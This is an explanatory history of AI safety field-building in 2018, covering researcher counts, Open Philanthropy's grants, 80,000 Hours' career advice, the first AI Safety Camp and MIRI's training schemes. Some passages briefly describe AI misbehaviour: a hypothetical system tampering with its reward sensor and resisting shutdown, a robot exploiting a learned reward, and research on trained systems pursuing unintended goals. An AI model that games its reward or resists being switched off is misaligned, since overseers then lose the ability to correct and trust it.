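# AI safety field-building and funding in 2018

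## The field at the start of 2018 and its shortage of researchers

AI safety is research meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. AI alignment is the part of it that tries to make such systems do what people intend. At the start of 2018, probably fewer than a hundred people did this work full time, most of them in a few university groups, one small non-profit and the safety teams of two AI laboratories. Funding had grown quickly over the previous three years, and most funders thought that suitable people had become harder to find than money. Several organisations therefore turned to field-building, which means enlarging a research field by recruiting, training and funding people and bringing them together, rather than doing the research itself. Much of the early money and many of the recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that uses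 evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good.

### The research and the groups that did it

A standard example of the technical problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The AI laboratory DeepMind had built such a system to play Atari games, with the score as its reward. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky described how a much more capable system working outside a game might alter its own reward sensor to report the highest possible value, then avoid being switched off. This would be a formally correct solution to the problem the designers set, but not one that anyone wanted. Testing might miss the behaviour, because it might not appear until the system was sophisticated enough and had seen enough of the real world to discover it.

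Daniel Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, named two research areas as priorities: reward learning and reliability. Most of what people care about is hard to measure, so reward learning researchers try to build systems that work out people's goals by interacting with them and act cautiously when unsure. Reliability researchers study how a system trained on a narrow range of situations can behave sensibly in others. A smaller group worked on AI strategy, the study of what governments and companies should do as the technology develops.

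Five organisations did most of the work:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley was the oldest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 under another name, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, and by 2018 it did mostly mathematical research on alignment.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford dated from 2005. Its best-known member, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had brought the subject to a wide public with the book *Superintelligence* in 2014.
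- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at UC Berkeley in 2016 under Stuart Russell, a senior figure in academic AI. It was one of the few places where a student could take a PhD on the subject.
- DeepMind, a London laboratory that belongs to Google, had a safety team inside a staff of about 700.
- OpenAI, then a San Francisco non-profit, also had a safety team, though most of its work went into making AI more capable. In 2017 the two laboratories' teams jointly published a method in which a person rates a system's behaviour and the system learns from the ratings.

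AI safety was also becoming more respectable. A newsletter on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, quoted the safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna on the main machine learning conference of December 2017. Krakovna thought near-term safety was now mainstream there and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream".

### How many people worked on it

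Nobody kept a register of the field, and the estimates depend heavily on who counts as a member.

| Year described | Estimate | How it was reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 technical researchers | Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, from memory, in 2022 |
| September 2018 | 37 with a safety focus, and 38 part-time | A spreadsheet of individual researchers |
| 2018 | About 75 technical researchers | A growth curve fitted in 2022, read backwards |
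| 2018 | 134 technical researchers | A 2025 list of organisations, keeping those that existed by 2018 |
| 2020 | About 50 technical researchers | A figure in the news outlet Vox |
| 2022 | About 300 technical, 100 non-technical | Organisation by organisation |
| 2025 | About 600 technical, 500 non-technical | Organisation by organisation |

The spreadsheet deserves the most weight for 2018 because it was compiled that year from individual researchers. Most of the people it covered had at least a PhD, and most were mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly anything a human can. Counting each part-timer as half a post gives 56 full-time equivalents. The true figure may be ten or so higher, since it is unclear whether the 37 include MIRI's staff. Even a single group was hard to count. One estimate for CHAI's Berkeley branch in 2018 ranged from 8 to 11, because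 new PhD students arrived in August and some summer interns stayed on.

The figure of 134 is almost certainly too high. The 2025 list uses each organisation's recent size for every year since its founding. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, which opened during 2018, is therefore counted as 20 people from its first year. The same method gave about 50 people for 2015, and the list's compiler accepted that this was too many after someone who was around at the time remembered 30 at most.

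Counts for recent years are more likely to be too low than too high. The 2025 list covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety and misses academics who do similar work under other labels. A CHAI researcher objected that it gave the centre 10 technical staff when the real number was nearer 18. Despite this uncertainty, the field has clearly grown around tenfold since 2018. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to complete training fellowships in 2026, roughly twice the total on the 2025 list. The field is still small compared with the industry it studies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. The gap was even wider in 2018, when about 8,500 people attended the largest machine learning conference and a rough guess put the number of researchers advancing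 AI's capabilities at 10,000.

### Was the shortage one of people or of posts?

A field is talent-constrained when a lack of suitable people holds it back more than a lack of money does. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people in and around effective altruism, did much to spread the idea. Its 2015 article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* argued that the movement put too much weight on "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and too little on gaining the expertise for direct work. One of its examples was AI safety, where donors were ready to give more but good researchers to fund were scarce.

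Dewey, who ran AI grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described a "chickens and eggs" problem. A research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet and agree on which questions matter. Each is hard to get without the others. University grants typically pay for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students, so a student whose professor had no interest in safety had no obvious source of support. Karnofsky had noticed in 2016 that few people at the organisations devoted to AI risk had substantial experience in mainstream AI research, and that mainstream departments gave their own members little incentive to take up the subject. As a result, very few people could both supervise a newcomer's work on safety and vouch for it to the rest of the discipline. The shortage was worse in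 AI strategy. Dewey knew of no academic field whose members already had the right mix of skills, and said Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build one.

Surveys seemed to confirm the diagnosis. 80,000 Hours polled leaders of effective altruism organisations every year, and on average they reported more trouble finding people than finding money. In the 2019 round they rated their talent constraint at 3 out of 5 and their funding constraint at 1. These surveys are weaker evidence about AI safety than they seem. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) had 37 respondents, most of whom answered at a leaders' meeting in Oakland that June. Only six came from the five organisations listed above, and four came from Open Philanthropy. The previous year's round, 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, named MIRI and FHI among its respondents'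 employers but neither CHAI nor the two laboratories. Both surveys also asked employers rather than job seekers. A director with money but no convincing candidate will report a shortage of talent, even if capable graduates also face a shortage of jobs because there are only a handful of vacancies in the world.

Critics sided with the graduate and asked why the leaders were not hiring faster if a good hire was worth as much as they said. The surveyors wrote a follow-up article on the question. Small organisations can absorb only a few new people a year, because somebody has to manage them, and having more applicants does not raise that limit. Some of the shortage was also plainly financial. Karnofsky believed in 2016 that some of the existing groups had substantial room for more funding, and a grant can pay for a missing PhD place. The critics' complaint had force because some applicants had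 taken the talk of a talent gap as a promise of work and were then rejected.

Others thought the general claim was too blunt to be useful. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a post that set off a debate in May 2018, argued that each cause's needs should be assessed separately. 80,000 Hours conceded some of this. Its *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* pointed out that academia, policy and companies could take in far more people than effective altruism non-profits could, and the organisation later added a note to its 2015 article saying that it was more useful to name the particular skills a problem lacks. This narrower claim holds up well for AI safety in 2018. The field was short of experienced researchers who could lead a project and train others, but that does not mean it could have employed everyone who wanted to join.

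### Open Philanthropy's bet

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made its first sizeable contribution to the field in 2015, when it put $1,186,000 towards a call for research proposals, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). It committed fully a year later with Karnofsky's essay. Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, judged the cause by the three tests it applied to every cause.

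On importance, the essay put the chance of "transformative AI", a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. The harm could come from deliberate misuse or from accidents with systems pursuing the wrong goal. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but he thought the stakes were high enough for a modest probability to matter. On neglectedness, there was no other private funder of similar size, since Elon Musk, who had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's programme, was now concentrating on OpenAI. Tractability had long been Karnofsky's main doubt, because early work on such a distant technology could easily prove useless. His view had shifted because there was a real possibility that the technology was not so distant, and because conversations had turned up concrete technical problems to work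 on. Even if the early research came to nothing, it would produce people who understood the subject.

Karnofsky acknowledged in the essay that Open Philanthropy's closest advisers might form an echo chamber, and that publicity about AI risk might make researchers hostile or lead to clumsy regulation. Staff had asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside their circle, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but several prominent people whom they suspected of scepticism had declined to talk. Few "shovel-ready" grants were available, and senior staff time was scarcer than money. Karnofsky hoped to fund, among other things, "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and similar programmes for people who would know both machine learning and its risks.

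Dewey later added that one reason to put field-building first is that a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing, whereas nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future to learn which interventions work.

The foundation's spending on AI risk rose fast. It had given about $7.5 million by the autumn of 2016, most of it in a $5.5 million grant to launch CHAI, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2017 alone it gave about $40 million, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*. Of this, $30 million went to OpenAI and $6.5 million to three technical research groups, including MIRI.

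The OpenAI grant paid $10 million a year for three years in general support. Open Philanthropy (2017) stated that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on risk. On the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

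Critics objected at once. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) treated the grant as the price of the seat. For the supply of researchers, it mattered more that little of the 2017 total could pay for new ones. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million that year. The OpenAI grant was worth more than that annually, but it supported a laboratory whose main work was not safety. Open Philanthropy's other grants that year came to about $10 million, and several were meant to last for years.

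### From first interest to a paid post

The route into the field, often called the researcher pipeline, had five rough stages in 2018. Newcomers first became interested, which might happen through Bostrom's book, an online forum or a local effective altruism group. They then got advice, mainly from 80,000 Hours, on whether and how to pursue the subject. Next they tried a short research project, through the AI Safety Camp, new that year, or MIRI's programmes, to find out whether they liked the work and had any talent for it. The fourth stage was funded training, usually a PhD, with a stipend from a supervisor's grant or from a fellowship of the kind Open Philanthropy was about to offer. The last stage was a paid post at a laboratory, university or non-profit, or a grant to work independently.

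Not everyone passed through all five. Research engineers, who build and run machine learning experiments, often needed no PhD and could go from a first project to a job. But a student who began an American PhD in autumn 2018 could expect to finish in about 2023.

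## 80,000 Hours' advice on how to enter the field

80,000 Hours aimed its advice at talented graduates aged about 20 to 35 and tried to move them into jobs where they could do more good. By December it had the equivalent of 12.6 full-time staff and had spent $1.4 million over the year, according to its annual review (80,000 Hours, 2019). Open Philanthropy renewed its support that year with a general grant of $510,000, according to its *80,000 Hours — General Support (2018)*. The grant equalled more than a third of 80,000 Hours' spending that year.

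Most people knew the organisation through its free website, which had 1.6 million visitors in 2018. A smaller, more committed audience followed the podcast, whose interviews often lasted two or three hours. Its subscribers rose from 4,000 to 15,000 during the year. Personal advice was much harder to get. Advisers spoke to 217 people, while 3,800 joined a waiting list. The staff most wanted to reach what they called "tier 1" applicants, such as a computer science graduate from one of the world's top 20 universities who had read about AI safety and wanted help getting into a suitable graduate programme. Advisers discussed these applicants' options with them and introduced them to people in the field. 80,000 Hours found that almost all of the most valuable career changes it recorded had involved personal contact with its staff or with other people in effective altruism.

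80,000 Hours chose problems by asking how important, neglected and solvable they were, much as Karnofsky did at Open Philanthropy. It also gave great weight to the long-term future, so it ranked possible global catastrophes higher. In 2018 technical AI safety research was one of its "priority paths", the careers it most wanted suitable readers to enter. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked Leike, a member of DeepMind's safety team, why the problem was so pressing. He answered that AI was improving fast and could do a great deal of good, but that people needed to understand its risks beforehand. He added that very few people were thinking hard about several important technical questions.

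### The research route

Leike was a research scientist, the kind of job the academic route led to. He advised students to start with an undergraduate degree in computer science and mathematics, and to choose harder courses over easier ones. They should publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD and find a supervisor who would have plenty of time for them. They should also go to the main conferences and meet their future colleagues. After that they could apply to a laboratory such as DeepMind.

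Leike's own work gives an idea of the job. He helped develop the 2017 method of learning from a person's ratings. The researchers wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. One part of the system learned to predict these choices and turned its predictions into a reward, which another part learned to maximise. When the person stopped giving ratings during training, the robot began to make movements unlike any the predictor had learned from. The predictor still scored them, and the robot sometimes learned strange behaviour that nobody had intended.

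Leike suggested that readers judge their fit for this work by whether they became obsessed with puzzles and kept returning to questions that nobody could answer. A researcher has to be comfortable with the unknown. An undergraduate degree is a poor test of this because it mostly rewards quickly understanding and remembering what others have already worked out. Researchers in a team must also be able to explain new ideas clearly.

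### The engineering route

Research engineers could often skip the PhD. Catherine Olsson, who held such a post at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, explained how to get one in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). Applicants needed a degree in computer science or another technical subject, or comparable experience. They had to be good enough programmers to pass a software engineering interview at Google, and they usually had to be willing to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Anyone who met these conditions could apply at once for certain posts at OpenAI, MIRI and Ought, a small research organisation, which did not require experience of machine learning. For other posts Olsson recommended some months of preparation:

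1. Find out whether the daily work appeals. Debugging a machine learning system differs from ordinary programming, and Olsson suggested reading two accounts of its difficulties, one of them by someone who had tried to reproduce a single research paper.
2. Learn the basics, either through an online course for a few hours a week or by persuading an employer to allow some machine learning at work.
3. Choose a branch of machine learning that matters to a particular laboratory, read a few dozen of its main papers and rebuild some of the most important algorithms. This takes at least 200 hours, so it is worth emailing the team first to check the plan.
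4. Apply, naming research areas that the laboratory really works on. Anyone who cannot get a safety post can take a related job, or a one-year residency at a technology company, and try again later.

Rebuilding published algorithms was both training and a test of suitability, because it resembled a research engineer's daily work. Olsson told readers not to attempt original research at this stage, and not to worry about whether the algorithms related to safety.

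Daniel Ziegler had done much the same earlier that year. In January 2018 he was a strong programmer with only basic knowledge of machine learning, although he had started a PhD in it at Stanford before dropping out. He asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what to learn, and spent about six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning full time with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers from a list of 50 important ones, spending about an hour and a half reading each and half an hour discussing it. The programming mattered more than the reading, and they rebuilt a handful of algorithms, taking two to ten days for each. They tested these on very easy tasks before trying harder ones such as Atari games. When a program worked badly, they reviewed the code and tracked measurements that might reveal a bug, rather than just adjusting the settings. They improved one algorithm until it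 performed almost as well as OpenAI's version. OpenAI hired Ziegler, and MIRI also offered him a job, according to 80,000 Hours' (2018) notes to a podcast with him and Olsson.

Both of them expected that others could do the same. One success is weak evidence for that, and Ziegler had unusual advantages. Stanford had already admitted him to a PhD, the head of the team had told him what to study, and he could study for up to 12 hours a day. Ryan Carey, who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours, had a wider view because many software engineers asked him how to make the switch. He thought the bar was "high, but not insanely so", and that someone with a couple of years as an engineer at Google and an interest in AI had a fair chance at a top laboratory (Bye 2019, *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*).

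It therefore made sense for a strong programmer to try engineering first. A few hundred hours of preparation that came to nothing would waste far less time than an abandoned PhD, which might have taken Ziegler six years to finish. A PhD was still better preparation for people who wanted to choose their own research questions. The vast majority of people who lead AI safety research have one, according to *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours' current guide to the career.

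### What 80,000 Hours measured

80,000 Hours judged its success by how many people's career plans it had changed. It counted a change when someone reported, in a survey or to an adviser, that they had altered their plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then rated the change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on how much more good they expected the person to do than if 80,000 Hours had not existed.

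| Rating | Example | Recorded in 2017 | Recorded in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging to give away part of one's income | 632 | 487 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school in order to work on AI safety | 50 | 38 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at FHI or OpenAI | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | A similar change with about ten times the effect | 1 | 0 |

The total fell from 2,211 points to 1,713, against a target of 2,200. 80,000 Hours attributed this mainly to the lack of another 1,000-point change, and thought it had also become stricter about awarding 10 points. The rise in 100-point changes is encouraging, but is weak evidence about the 2018 advice because people who reached that rating did so on average 1.2 years after speaking to an adviser, and some took more than three years.

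Technical AI safety accounts for only part of these figures. All the 100-point changes and most of the 10-point ones concerned global catastrophic risks or "meta" work such as building up effective altruism, and these categories include biosecurity, policy and administration as well as AI. *80,000 Hours annual review released* puts technical AI safety first in its list of the fields where 80,000 Hours mainly placed people in 2017. The organisation recorded fewer changes into technical AI safety in 2018 because staff had raised their standard for recommending the path. With the 2018 review they published the stories of seven people. Three had gone into AI policy or governance, and one, Zac Kenton, had gone into technical research. Kenton was doing a PhD in theoretical physics when he found the 80,000 Hours career guide. An adviser later introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan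 how to publish in machine learning, and he went on to a research post in the subject at Oxford.

Some of these people would have made the same move anyway. 80,000 Hours tried to allow for this, and in some cases cut its estimate of a change's value by 80% or more. It also pointed out a flaw in the method. Suppose one group spends 49 hours helping someone change career, another spends one hour, and the person needed both. Each group can claim the whole benefit, because the change would not have happened without it. If either group's help would have been enough, neither can claim anything. In a field as small as AI safety, a newcomer might deal with several organisations in a year, so adding up the organisations' claims would count some people more than once.

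80,000 Hours also tried to find out which skills employers lacked. Its 2018 survey of effective altruism leaders gave results similar to the previous year's, and respondents valued policy and research roles highly. After discussing the answers, the staff put less trust in the large sums that leaders said their recent hires were worth. In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, published that November, they wrote more specifically that the AI field needed machine learning researchers who understood safety, especially any who could set a direction for others. It also needed people who could run small non-profits or institutes, researchers who could bring order to vague strategic questions, and policy experts with the standing to take influential government jobs, and few new graduates fitted any of these descriptions.

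### More applicants than posts

The main complaint about 80,000 Hours was that it encouraged more people to apply than there were posts for. Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts shows how large the gap could be. It advertised the jobs in February, partly through the 80,000 Hours podcast, and finished hiring in December. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, did not say how many people applied, but one applicant later put the number at "many hundreds". More than 100 had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims. The selection process included three paid take-home tests and an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a paid three-month trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, and a fifth person who did so well on the tests that no trial was needed.

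Muehlhauser, who led the search, concluded that there was plenty of talent but that Open Philanthropy could not yet use it. Much of the work was new, so the staff had few training materials and no finished examples to show people. They usually could not tell whether someone suited the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people they turned away could have excelled there. Connections also helped. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the tests, 90% had heard of the jobs through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and three of the five people hired might not have applied without personal encouragement. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that Open Philanthropy had decided not to run such a large trial in 2019.

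In early 2019, *After one year of applying for EA jobs* described a pseudonymous applicant's 20 applications to organisations in and around effective altruism, which had taken seven to eight weeks of full-time work and produced no offers. The applicant had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. They had so often heard that the movement badly needed people that they felt the real message was "we meant capable people. Not you."

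Others replied with their own figures. One had spent about 70 hours on applications in 2018, plus a paid work trial, and had found a job. Another had spent about 100 hours and won a place on a research programme at FHI, but could afford the search only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and parents to fall back on. A third had made over 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months and reported worsening depression and anxiety.

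People with bad experiences are more likely to write about them, and one commenter noted that scientists looking for a professorship may also submit 50 or more applications. Most of the jobs in these accounts were in administration, grantmaking or general research, which are open to able graduates from many subjects. Open Philanthropy's analysts were generalists too. Engineers who wanted to work on AI safety probably had better odds. Carey was fairly optimistic about their chances, and according to Olsson's guide, research engineering jobs on safety teams were likely to be less competitive than those outside safety.

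80,000 Hours had answered part of the complaint before these accounts appeared. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* argued that employers usually lack a skill because few people have it, so most applicants will fail. A typical employer accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, and an employer three times as keen to hire would still reject most of them. The article said readers should test their suitability without committing much time or money, keep a backup plan and probably not quit their jobs. 80,000 Hours staff had also seen employers get so many good applicants that they could not choose between the best, for jobs that would have been hard to fill two years earlier.

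This was sensible advice, but it came three years after the original article on talent gaps. Koehler (2019), in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*, admitted that it had also helped less than 80,000 Hours might have hoped. Koehler was about to join the staff but wrote in a personal capacity. 80,000 Hours had also contributed to the trouble by giving too much prominence to effective altruism organisations, simply because its small staff knew them best. Koehler urged readers to look for the best career open to them and to stop measuring themselves against a single list of the world's best careers. In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, agent18 complained that 80,000 Hours was still describing shortages of researchers and operations staff in October 2019.

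### The advice since 2018

80,000 Hours still presents a PhD and engineering as the two main ways into experimental AI safety work, and it now describes a separate route for mathematicians into theoretical research. In February 2022 it added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that they needed to know less about AI safety than the guide implied. 80,000 Hours is now more open about how hard it is to get a job, which it blames on a shortage of managers.

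Its tests of suitability have also become more specific. DeepMind's safety team has said it would probably interview an engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, a standard close to Olsson's. A hiring manager at the AI company Anthropic would interview anyone who could fix a very serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work. Standards for PhD admission have risen more clearly. Leike recommended at least one paper before applying, whereas 80,000 Hours now thinks a place at a top-20 department probably requires two, one as first author at a workshop and one as third author at a major conference.

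People are making the old complaint again, this time about AI in particular. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), Nick Laing wrote that there did not seem to be enough jobs for half of the good people who wanted to work on AI. Laing asked whether, if organisations lacked the managers to take these people on, the field should create more jobs before calling for more people. One of 80,000 Hours' advisers wrote in *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating* that many of the people they now speak to already want to use their careers to do good, but need help with a tough job market.

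## The first AI Safety Camp and MIRI's training programmes

80,000 Hours advised its readers to test whether research suited them before committing years to it. Engineers could do this alone by reimplementing published algorithms. People who wanted to try original research needed a problem, colleagues and feedback, which few places outside universities and laboratories offered. In 2018 a group of volunteers started the AI Safety Camp, which cost very little and accepted most applicants. MIRI ran several better-funded programmes, partly to find future staff.

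### From a small pilot to a full camp

Linda Linsefors had a PhD in theoretical physics and had studied AI safety online for about a year. She wanted people to work with, and in November 2017 she went to an effective altruism conference in London to look for what she later called a "multiplayer solution". Her idea was to rent a house and invite others in the same position to try research together. Within a week she had four fellow organisers. Remmelt Ellen ran operations for a Dutch effective altruism group, Tom McGrath was a mathematics PhD student in London, Nandi Schoots was a data scientist and David Kristoffersson had managed software projects at Ericsson. They lived in different countries, worked unpaid and planned the event by video call.

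The organisers published their proposal, the AI Safety Research Camp, in early 2018, and designed it around the shortage of experienced researchers. Newcomers would organise their own projects. Experts would give a few hours at the start to help choose a question that a team could answer, and a few more at the end to comment on drafts. The organisers knew this would favour modest extensions of existing work, because a team could not finish anything open-ended in the time. They accepted this because part of their aim was to produce new researchers, who could take on riskier questions later.

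The organisers planned to test the format in April with a small group in a 12-person flat on Gran Canaria, then hold the main camp in July. By February, 32 people had applied, and most of the applications were good. The organisers booked an entire hostel and turned the pilot into the main event, which left them three months less to prepare.

### How the camp worked

The organisers interviewed every applicant and accepted 25, four of whom could not come. Acceptance was conditional on finding a team. Participants wrote down the topics they wanted to work on, and after a series of calls they formed five teams around the most popular ones.

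The teams then had about six weeks to prepare online, so that they would not spend the camp reading papers. Some divided up the reading, while others wrote research proposals and got comments from established researchers, including Krakovna and FHI's Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans.

The camp lasted ten days and had no teachers. The organisers expected participants to believe already that AI safety mattered, so they did not try to persuade them. The teams worked together on most days, presented their ideas on the fourth day and their results on the tenth, and had one and a half days off in between. Halfway through, there were sessions for teams that were stuck. In some, participants explained a problem aloud to a partner; in others, members of different teams helped each other with their biggest obstacles. A few people found the sessions surprisingly useful, but they took time that the teams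 wanted for research, and the organisers recommended making them optional and moving them to the evening.

The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 a participant, not counting some items that the organisers paid for with their own money. The largest gift, €4,000, came from Lotta and Claes Linsefors. Greg Colbourn, who was setting up a hotel in Blackpool with free accommodation for researchers, gave €3,430. MIRI gave €3,223 and the Centre for Effective Altruism €2,961. The organisers passed on the remaining €2,000 or so to the next camp.

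### Two of the projects

One team worked with gridworlds, simple games in which a system moves around a board of squares. DeepMind (2017) had released a set of them, each isolating one safety problem. In one game, a system learned to avoid lava during training, then ran into it when the lava was somewhere else. In another, the system could cause an irreversible side effect on the way to its goal, and both standard learning methods that DeepMind tried produced this mistake. The camp team worked on this side-effects problem, published a blog post about their work, and prepared their code for inclusion in DeepMind's collection. The organisers had suggested this sort of project in their proposal because several people could each try a different solution to the same small problem.

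Linsefors joined a more theoretical team, which studied systems whose surroundings react to their habits as well as to their individual actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car switches at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers cannot tell which to expect. Careful driving will probably look better, because it prevents accidents and takes only a little longer. But if thousands of these cars are on the road and are known to drive carefully, other drivers may cut in front of them, making careful driving slower and reducing its safety benefit.

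The team analysed such cases with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy. A player can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that always holds 5 points. A predictor that knows the player's habits has already put 10 points in the closed box if it expects the player to leave the open box alone, and nothing otherwise. A player who always takes only the closed box therefore gets 10 points each time, and one who always takes both gets 5. Yet whatever the player's habit, taking both boxes on a particular occasion is worth 5 points more than taking one, so a system that learns the value of each action from experience will move towards taking both.

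Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner of this type settles on a policy, each action the policy chooses must be the best one available to an agent that follows that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. Always taking one box is the best policy in Newcomb's problem but is not ratifiable, so the learner cannot settle on it. In another puzzle, Death predicts a traveller's policy and waits in whichever of two cities the traveller is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to pick a city at random with equal chances. A common type of learner, which nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest, cannot do this, so it never settles on a policy.

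### Results and problems

The organisers had set two goals for the July camp but applied them to the April one instead. They wanted at least three draft papers that other researchers found promising, and they wanted at least three participants to get funding or a research post in AI safety or strategy within a year.

The organisers counted the second goal as met in less than a month, after Paul Christiano agreed to fund the team working on bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited powers of reasoning. The grant was worth $30,000, according to a later funding appeal by the AI Safety Camp. One grant to one team was probably enough to meet the goal, which would make it a fairly easy target. Many participants were also already junior researchers, or had decided to enter the field before they came. At least two others changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more said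 they felt more motivated or more confident about doing research. These answers are encouraging, but the organisers collected them soon after an enjoyable ten days.

The camp probably missed the first goal. In June 2018 only the Newcomb team was writing a paper, which came out three years later at one of the main machine learning conferences. The first camp seems to have produced no other published papers.

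Many of the problems came from the decision to hold the main camp earlier than planned. The organisers rushed out documents and did not spend enough time comparing venues. They chose participants, topics and teams together, so accepted applicants did not know for some time whether they would have a team. One team of five split in two because its topic was too small, and the organisers recommended a maximum of four people per team in future.

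Finding advisers was harder. Many senior researchers were slow to answer emails, so if the organisers waited until the teams had chosen their topics, replies might come too late. If they wrote earlier, they would approach many people with the wrong expertise. In the end the teams had to contact advisers themselves. The organisers had asked little of experts, but even a few hours were hard to get at short notice.

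Most of the organisers were exhausted afterwards and did not want to lead another camp soon. Some participants took over and, with the Czech effective altruism association, arranged a second camp near Prague for 4–14 October. It was free to attend and followed seven weeks of online preparation, according to the AI Safety Camp's announcement. Participants liked the ten days of joint work much more than the preparation, and some had expected more help from senior researchers.

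### MIRI's programmes

MIRI had much more money. It spent about $3.75 million in 2018, nearly $1 million more than planned, and used part of the extra money for recruitment. It wanted to hire ten new research staff by the end of 2019. Its new lines of research needed software engineers, who were easier to hire than the mathematicians it had mostly looked for before.

MIRI ran its AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which were mainly for engineers, with the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that taught reasoning techniques. The workshops were free and by invitation. Participants discussed the risks from AI, learned about the work of MIRI and other groups, and considered whether they could contribute, while MIRI's staff got to know possible recruits. MIRI held eight of these workshops in 2018. One participant joined its staff full time, four became interns, and MIRI thought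 about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to work for other safety organisations. The new employee was probably Ben Weinstein-Raun, a former engineer at a self-driving car company, whom MIRI named that summer as a hire from the workshops. MIRI did not say how many people attended, so the share who changed career is unknown.

The AI Summer Fellows Program, also run with the Center for Applied Rationality, was more like the camp. It lasted two and a half weeks and ended with a burst of writing that participants published online. One participant argued that a system that learns from human behaviour cannot learn values that humans have not yet learned themselves. More than 170 people applied for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places in 2017, so the share of applicants who could get in fell from 40% to under 18%. MIRI thought the 2018 fellows had gone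 deeper into alignment problems than earlier ones and had started more lasting collaborations, though it gave no figures.

MIRI also took on nine research interns during the year, for about two and a half months each. They cost around $170,000, or nearly $19,000 a person, partly because MIRI had raised its pay to compete for engineers. It wanted to hire three of them and had made offers to two by the time of its annual review. One of the interns, Evan Hubinger, was the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which is about the risk that a trained system might pursue a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. Joar Skalse, from the camp's Newcomb team, was a co-author. Linsefors also spent time at MIRI that summer, and CHAI (2018) listed her among MIRI's participants at a joint workshop for the two organisations' interns in August.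 Because people took part in several programmes, it is hard to credit any one of them with a newcomer's later career.

The smallest scheme, MIRI's retraining programme, offered a stipend and guidance for three to six months to people who had strong technical skills but could not afford to stop working while they learned about AI safety. Open Philanthropy funded it with $150,000. There was no formal application process. Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer who had recently joined MIRI, chose the candidates, and anyone interested could email him. MIRI spent $54,000 on two people in 2018. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit through which companies and other groups work together on responsible AI. That is a good result for an average of $27,000 a person, but the results of two hand-picked candidates are weak evidence of how the scheme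 would have worked on a larger scale.

MIRI added three research staff in 2018. At the time of its review, it expected to have added six to eight by the end of 2019, short of its target. Outsiders could not easily judge what the recruits achieved, because MIRI had decided to keep its new research private by default.

### How many researchers did the camp produce?

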